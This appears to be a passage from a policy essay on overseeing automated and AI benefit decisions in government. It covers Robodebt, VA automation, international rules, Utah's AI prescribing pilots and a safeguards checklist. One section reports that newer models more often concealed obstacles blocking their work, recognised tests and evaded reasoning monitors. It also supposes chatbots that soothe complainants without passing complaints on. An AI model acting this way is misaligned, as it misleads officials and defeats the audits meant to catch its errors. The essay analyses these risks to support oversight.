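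Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists risk assessments, notice, explanations, a public register and audits by the Ombudsman among the bill's measures. Officials would have to be able to override high-risk systems, and agencies generally could not automate discretionary judgements. That last rule comes closest to addressing the error in the job seeker cancellations. The bill is a private member's bill, so it needs support from other parties to become law.

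Federal agencies in the United States have a more direct duty to stop using a system. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies have to test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and were then to stop any use that did not meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations. So the duty depends largely on officials inside the agency, and people harmed by a system cannot normally enforce it.

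On 5 February 2026 Britain replaced its general prohibition on significant, wholly automated decisions with a more permissive system of safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Organisations must tell people about the automation, let them make representations, offer human intervention and allow them to contest the result (Travers Smith, *UK's data protection reforms take effect*). Under the regulator's draft guidance, an official who merely rubber-stamps a program's recommendation does not count as human involvement (Stevens & Bolton). Michigan's investigators, who relied on the same averaged wages as the computer, might have struggled to pass that test. Burges Salmon (2026) expected a statutory code of practice later that year.

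Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law still prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects by default, although governments can authorise exceptions with safeguards. The EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of such decisions, and that a complex description of an algorithm is not enough (Hogan Lovells). The separate AI Act treats systems that decide eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. An agency must suspend such a system and tell the authorities if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the later date for benefit systems is December 2027.

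| Rule | Start date | What people get | Can it halt a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian privacy duty | 10 December 2026 | General information in a privacy policy | No |
| Western Australian law | 1 July 2026 | Notice, an explanation and human intervention on request | No, but it can change single decisions |
| Australian federal framework | Promised in July 2026 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Chaney's bill | Not yet law | Notice, an explanation and review | It would bar some kinds of automation |
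| US memorandum | April 2025, with a year to comply | A way to appeal | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver |
| UK data protection law | 5 February 2026 | Notice, human intervention and a right to contest | Only if the regulator or a court orders it |
| EU data protection law | May 2018 | An explanation and, in most cases, human intervention | Yes, by order, if no exception applies |
| EU AI Act | December 2027, originally August 2026 | An explanation of the system's role | Yes |

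The clearest duties to stop a system don't cover the kind of software in which most of the past errors occurred. Both the US memorandum and the AI Act exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt, MiDAS and the program that cancelled job seekers' payments were all software of this kind. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, and MiDAS belonged to a state. Data protection law does cover software that follows fixed rules, but a regulator has to learn of a problem before it can order anyone to stop.

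### The case against heavy duties

Every safeguard uses staff time that an agency could spend paying benefits. Suppose an agency makes a million automated decisions a year, and a new law requires an official to spend 20 minutes checking each one. That would take about 333,000 hours a year, or 208 full-time staff. If the agency cannot hire them, people entitled to benefits will wait longer, and most will gain nothing from the check because the decisions about them were already correct.

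Manual decisions can also be worse. If the program is wrong in 1% of cases and officials would be wrong in 3%, returning to manual work would raise the number of mistakes from 10,000 to 30,000 a year. Norway's benefits agency misapplied the law for at least seven years, and computers played little part in the errors. Chaney accepts part of this argument. She told parliament that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than a person alone (The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*), and in *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026) she promised "minimal, risk-based compliance requirements".

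These objections are strong against a duty to check every decision, but weaker if the duty covers only decisions that hurt people. If 5% of the million decisions cut a payment or demand money, spending 20 minutes checking each of those would take about ten staff instead of 208. Approvals would go out as quickly as before. The checks would still be of little use if officials had only ten minutes per case, no payslips to consult, and a manager who expected them to agree with the computer.

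A duty to suspend a system burdens an agency even less, since it requires almost nothing until a warning arrives. However, weak warnings could stop useful systems. Someone who wanted to block fraud checks, for instance, could keep commissioning legal opinions against them. A time limit on each pause would contain that problem, as would requiring new evidence before the same objection could trigger another pause.

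## Overseeing more capable AI in government

The programs behind Robodebt and MiDAS could compare two income figures and issue a demand. The AI available in 2026 can also read a medical file, write the reasons for a decision and carry out the next steps itself. Many lessons from the earlier programs still apply, because a misreading of the law produces wrong decisions whatever software applies it. But some errors will be harder to see and prove without a fixed formula to check.

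### What agencies use AI for

The United States publishes an unusually detailed list of its government's AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 federal agencies in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Only about half were running or in a pilot. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 105% because it starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, whereas Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects.

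Agencies classed 445 of these uses as high-impact, and most of those are at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays disability benefits to former soldiers. In July 2026, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, told a House subcommittee that VA had reported 40 AI uses in 2023 and 367 by December 2025 (Thomas, 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*). VA expects generative AI, which writes text, to take in and sort documents and to help with the "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims. The disability program paid more than $195 billion to 6.9 million veterans and relatives in fiscal year 2025.

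VA uses another model to detect thieves who redirect veterans' payments to their own bank accounts. VA says that one or two in every 1,000 account changes are fraudulent. Suppose the true figure is 1.5, and the model catches 90% of the thefts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest changes. Out of 100,000 changes, it would flag 135 thefts and about 1,000 honest changes. VA sends flagged changes to investigators, which is sensible when most of them could be honest. If it stopped the payments before investigating, as HMRC did with child benefit, it would cut off about seven honest veterans for every theft it caught.

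Tax and welfare offices elsewhere are also using AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* covers the IRS's use of AI for tax compliance, fraud detection and services to taxpayers. In *Social Security Benefits*, the British minister Western (2026) told parliament that the benefits ministry was adopting AI to help staff get more decisions right first time.

The public can find out much less about the safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some required information about how agencies were limiting the risks. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register of the same data, found that for any given safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies had reported nothing. A safeguard may still exist when its entry is blank, but nobody outside the agency can check it.

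FedScoop reports that several federal agencies changed their lists of AI uses around April 2026, the deadline for high-impact uses to meet the rules. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label. The label applies only when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, so an agency can argue that the rules don't apply to a system because an official makes the final choice. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Her test would also cover cases where officials approve whatever the computer proposes.

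### VA's existing automation

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) still makes errors with older, rule-based automation. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* examined a program that uses fixed rules to award benefits to the families of veterans who died from service-related conditions. The program decided some claims without any human involvement. Between September 2023 and August 2024, at least 8,000 decisions or letters had problems such as incomplete summaries of the evidence and missing findings in the family's favour. Those findings can matter in a later dispute because they normally bind the officials who look at the claim next. At least 2% of the decisions contained legal errors, which led to an estimated 2.7 million dollars in improper payments.

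The inspector general found similar errors in cases up to November 2025, more than two years after the start of the period it had reviewed. It also found that VA's quality checks were less rigorous for automated claims than for claims handled by people. Automated claims need the stricter checks, because a faulty rule can harm far more families than a clerk's mistake. By July 2026 VA had rewritten its checklist for these reviews, but the recommendation to fix the automation itself was still open.

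A fixed rule fails in the same way every time, so an investigator who understands one wrong decision can usually find the others. A generative model may produce different results for two nearly identical files, and the investigator may not be able to explain why.

### Letters that sound right

Robodebt's letters did not explain the debts. Generative AI could write everybody a fluent explanation at almost no cost, but recipients needed an explanation they could check. Take the shop worker who earned 13,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. If a letter told her that the agency had assumed she earned 500 dollars in the fortnight ending 14 March and had no payslip for it, she could disprove the assumption in a minute. A letter saying that officials had carefully considered her employment history and found her income above the limit would be more polite than anything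 Robodebt sent, but no more useful, because it would not give her a specific figure to dispute.

People may contest a decision less often when it comes with a confident, well-written letter, but this is a conjecture. The effect could go the other way, since a detailed letter gives people more facts to dispute. An agency could settle the question fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people one of two versions of a letter and comparing how many in each group object, among those whose decisions it later finds to be wrong.

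When a program applies a formula, the formula explains the result, but a generative model can write reasons that read well without describing how it reached its result. Thomas warned Congress that even the designers of such systems may not fully understand how they produce their outputs. An examiner can partly address this by testing the system from the outside, as Dowding and Taylor recommend. If VA writes that it refused a claim because a medical report was missing, she can add the report and run the case again. If the model still refuses the claim, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

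AI may also answer the complaints about AI. A chatbot could calm people down without passing their complaints on. In James and John's experiment, British patients became more satisfied with a failing doctor's practice after hearing only that it had acknowledged the problem, and a chatbot can give that acknowledgement in response to every complaint. Whether this would happen with real benefit disputes is again conjecture. A chatbot could equally record every dispute in the person's own words, which the staff who settled Robodebt complaints by phone often did not do.

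Agencies may not be ready to use such records. VA's health service "does not have a formal mechanism to identify, track, or resolve" the risks of generative AI, according to the inspector general's memo quoted in FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*. The service had already given its clinical staff AI chat tools, and FedScoop reports that the weak oversight limited its ability to monitor errors. A nurse who notices that a tool has invented part of a patient's history can correct that patient's notes, but the health service has no formal way to find out whether the same error is occurring elsewhere.

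### Appeals and lawsuits without a formula

More capable AI changes merits review less than the other channels, because a tribunal member can still look at the payslips and decide the case afresh. But she may want to know what information the model had. By the time she hears the case, the agency may have replaced the model, and even the same model may give a different answer the second time. So when the agency makes the decision, it has to save the documents the model used, the instructions officials gave it, its output and its version number. Michigan could not produce evidence for its fraud findings even though its program followed fixed rules.

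More capable AI could make it harder for courts to correct many errors at once. Income averaging was one formula, so a ruling that it was unlawful applied to every debt based on it. If a model instead reads 100,000 files and gets 3% of them wrong for various reasons, a court can cancel any one of those decisions, but there may be no single legal mistake that invalidates them all. The people harmed would have to show a pattern, such as the model being wrong four times as often about casual workers, and they would need thousands of the agency's files to do it.

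This is a prediction about cases that mostly haven't reached the courts yet. Some AI errors will be much easier to challenge. If officials have written an instruction that misstates the law, such as telling the model to treat a missing reply as proof of income, people can challenge that instruction as readily as a formula. This is another reason to require agencies to keep and disclose their instructions.

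### One model in many offices

A White House budget official told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest US agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees a major AI chatbot in 2025, FedScoop reported. He named three products as examples. Most of these employees presumably use the chatbots for office work rather than to decide claims, but the rollout shows how quickly the same few models can spread through a government.

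If one of those models tends to misread a certain kind of payslip, the benefits office, the tax office and the tribunal's research assistant could all misread it, so a second opinion is worth much less than it seems. Suppose that a model gets 1,000 out of 100,000 decisions wrong. A separate check that catches 80% of the errors leaves 200. If the checker runs on the same model and repeats most of its mistakes, it might catch only 20% and leave 800. In both cases the agency could truthfully tell parliament that two systems had examined every decision. These percentages are invented, and an agency would have to measure how much models' mistakes overlap on benefit files.

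### When an update changes the behaviour

Robodebt's rules stayed the same until somebody changed them. An AI supplier may change the model, and the new version can be better at most things but worse at something that matters to the agency.

In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they performed about as well as the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception".

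These tests did not involve benefit claims, but the same failure would matter there. For example, an official might ask a model to check a claimant's income using payslips that will not open. If the model reports the problem, somebody can ask for new copies. But if it works from the annual total without saying so, the check will look finished to the official. Robodebt involved a similar mistake, because the lack of a reply was treated as evidence of a debt.

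OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An agency could probably do something similar, but only if it knew about the problem. If it had tested GPT-6 Astra and then switched to the new version, it would not have learned of the problem from its own test results.

The new models may also make some audits less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a model can tell that an auditor's test claimants are invented, it may treat real ones differently. Auditors can avoid this by checking a random sample of real decisions, chosen after the model has made them. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, so an agency should not rely on that reasoning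 alone to detect problems.

### Agencies that cannot leave their suppliers

An agency is also a customer, so Hirschman's question of whether customers can leave applies to it. If the agency cannot easily change suppliers, its supplier has less reason to fix faults quickly.

Brookings found that outside contractors helped build 72% of the fully operational AI uses for which agencies gave details. For uses still in development, contractors and in-house teams were about equally common. Since the start of 2025, federal agencies have advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. An agency without such staff will struggle to tell whether a supplier's explanation of an error is true, and even more to replace the supplier.

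Public bodies have struggled to replace older computer systems. VA failed three times in two decades to modernise its health records system and began a fourth attempt in 2017, which was still under way in 2026. In 2016 the Post Office abandoned a plan to replace Horizon with an IBM system. It was still paying Fujitsu to run Horizon in 2025, more than five years after a court had found the original version unreliable.

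AI models could be easier to replace, because officials instruct them in ordinary language and can give the same instructions to a competitor's model. But the agency would have to test the new model as thoroughly as it tested the old one, and a supplier that holds all the records of past decisions could make this difficult. The agency should address this before signing the contract, which can give it the records in a form that others can use and let it keep the old version of a model running while it tests the new one.

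### Whether officials catch the mistakes

Governments often answer concerns about AI by promising that a person makes the final decision. Dunton's *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP’s fraud strategy, NAO warns* reports that Western, the British minister, said this about decisions on benefit fraud and error. Michigan's experience is not encouraging, since the agency there later reversed many of its investigators' fraud findings too.

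Experiments have had mixed results. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for those who saw correct suggestions. Even people with relevant expertise and training let some of the errors through, although the study was small and the doctors were not treating real patients.

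In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction about a case along with other information that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and took place soon after the childcare benefit scandal, which had probably made them more careful. The results suggest that officials do not defer to algorithms more than to human experts, but they may still be too ready to accept advice from any source. The algorithm also gave only a simple score, so the experiments did not test how officials respond to one that gives persuasive reasons.

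The conditions of the job probably matter as much as the person doing it. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and an official checks 30 files a day, she will come across an error about once every three working days. She may also have to write a page to reject a decision that she could approve with one click.

An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as the researchers in Pakistan did. Suppose it slips 40 files with known mistakes into the normal workload and the reviewers catch 26 of them, or 65%. If they also found 13 genuine errors that month, there were probably about 20 in total, so about seven got through. The planted mistakes have to resemble the real ones, or the estimate will be too optimistic, and someone has to remove any that the reviewers miss before a letter goes out. The method costs little, and it gives a measured estimate where there would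 otherwise be only a minister's assurance.

### Using AI to find errors and help people object

AI can also help people whom a system has harmed. In one Robodebt case, staff overlooked the employer's confirmation in the file. A model that could read the whole file might well have found it before the debt collectors called.

AI could also make large corrections practical. At two hours per case, staff would have needed 866,000 hours to reassess all 433,000 Robodebt cases. If AI had been able to settle nine out of ten, staff could have reassessed the rest in about 87,000 hours. Even if auditors found no mistakes in a random sample of 300 cases the AI had settled, as many as 3,900 of its decisions could plausibly still be wrong, so everyone would need the right to ask for a person to review their case.

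Faiz Surani and colleagues measured this kind of work in California, where the state had ordered counties to find and strike out old deed clauses that barred people of certain races from buying homes. Santa Clara County had far more deeds than its staff could read, so the researchers trained a model to find the clauses. County lawyers reviewed what it found, and the researchers estimated that it saved 86,500 hours. A racist clause is much easier to recognise than a wrongly calculated benefit, which may depend on a document that is not in the file. But the project shows that an authority can review decades of records if it chooses to.

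A language model is well suited to sorting the free text of thousands of complaints into very narrow categories by cause. The alarm calculations above show how much sooner narrow categories reveal a fault. The agency might still not fix the cause, as happened when Human Services sorted its Robodebt complaints.

In a study published in 2024, Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave American legal aid workers access to AI tools, and about 90% of participants said they had become more productive. These self-reports do not show that more of their clients won. Still, the average Robodebt debt was too small to justify paying a lawyer, so cheaper help could lead to appeals that nobody would otherwise make. But a sharp rise in appeals could overwhelm a tribunal, and the delay would hurt people with good cases.

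Faster decisions are a benefit in themselves. VA's backlog of disability claims fell below 70,000 for the first time since February 2020, and U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs* reports that part of the credit goes to modernised technology, including AI in the early stages of a claim. Waiting an extra year for a correct decision also harms a veteran, even if no auditor will record an error.

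### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 the US state of Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should do limited harm.

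Suppose the AI moves to the second stage only if the physician finds no mistakes in the first. If the AI makes a mistake with 1% of patients, the chance that it makes none with the first 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| True error rate | Chance of no mistakes in 100 patients |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | Less than 1% |

The first stage is therefore good at stopping a bad system but poor at distinguishing an excellent system from one that is wrong 1% of the time. The second stage makes up for much of this, because a system with a 1% error rate has less than a 1% chance of getting through all 500 patients without a mistake. But about four of the 400 patients in the second stage would receive a wrong prescription before a physician saw it. These figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake. If she catches only half, the chance that the system gets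 through the first stage with no detected mistakes rises from 37% to 61%.

How well the third stage works depends on the size of the sample. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and physicians check 50 of them. With a 1% error rate, a weekly sample has a 39% chance of including at least one of the week's ten mistakes. That is enough to show within a month or so that mistakes occur, but not to show quickly that they have become more common. If an update tripled the error rate, the average sample would contain 1.5 mistakes instead of 0.5, and a single week's result could easily be due to chance. Returning to the first stage after every significant update would be much safer, because an AI with a 3% error rate has only a 5% chance of completing that stage without a mistake.

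Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic let an AI renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%. If the AI's error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no mistakes in 250 renewals would be 8%. Counting each class separately also makes sense, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of accuracy with diabetes drugs.

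On 20 April 2026, about three months after that pilot began, the Utah Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending it in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. State officials responded the next day, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) shows. Less than six months later, Utah approved the acne pilot, which lets an AI start a treatment as well as continue one. Doctors have a professional interest in who may prescribe, so their objection does not settle the matter. But the office weighing it also runs the program that grants the exemptions, which puts it in a similar position to an agency head who has promised savings.

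The contract with Nolla has some useful features. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the exemption to 12 months, so it ends unless somebody decides to continue it. Robodebt had no end date and ran until somebody decided to stop it. All the parties must sign any change to the company's safety protocol. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that its AI causes.

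A benefits agency could use the same stages, but it would need different case thresholds. Robodebt raised an average of about 475 debts a day, so it would have passed its 500th on the second day, long before anyone had found an old payslip or asked for a review. Each stage would need to last a minimum number of weeks as well as cover a set number of cases, and it would need a much larger sample from groups such as casual workers. Nolla's patients can go to a doctor instead, but people with a benefit claim have no such alternative. That is a reason to run the first stage for longer before letting AI cut anyone's payments.

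### A checklist for overseers

Few agencies could introduce all of the following safeguards at once. The power to pause should probably come first, because the other safeguards mostly produce warnings, and several of the agencies described above already had warnings.

| Safeguard | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Someone outside the project, such as the chief lawyer, can pause harmful decisions for a limited time | Managers leave a warning unanswered, as with the draft advice on Robodebt |
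| Lawyers compare the system's rules and instructions with the law before launch and after every amendment | The software works as designed but the design is unlawful, as with the job seeker cancellations |
| Letters name the records the system used and any that were missing | People cannot tell that a decision is wrong |
| The agency saves the file, instructions, output and model version for each decision | A tribunal or court cannot find out what happened |
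| Staff and chatbots record every dispute in the person's own words | Complaints disappear when somebody settles them one at a time |
| Independent auditors check random real decisions against original documents | Nobody complains, or the model behaves differently in a test |
| Managers plant known errors in reviewers' work | Officials approve whatever the computer proposes |
| A person or a different model does the second check | Two systems share the same blind spot |
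| Staged review starts again after each significant update | A new version behaves differently from the one the agency tested |
| Contracts guarantee access to records and time to test a replacement | The agency cannot leave its supplier |
| Permission to use the system expires unless somebody renews it | A system continues because stopping it takes a decision and carrying on does not |
| The agency refunds people from its own records without waiting for them to apply | Victims have to prove their case a second time |
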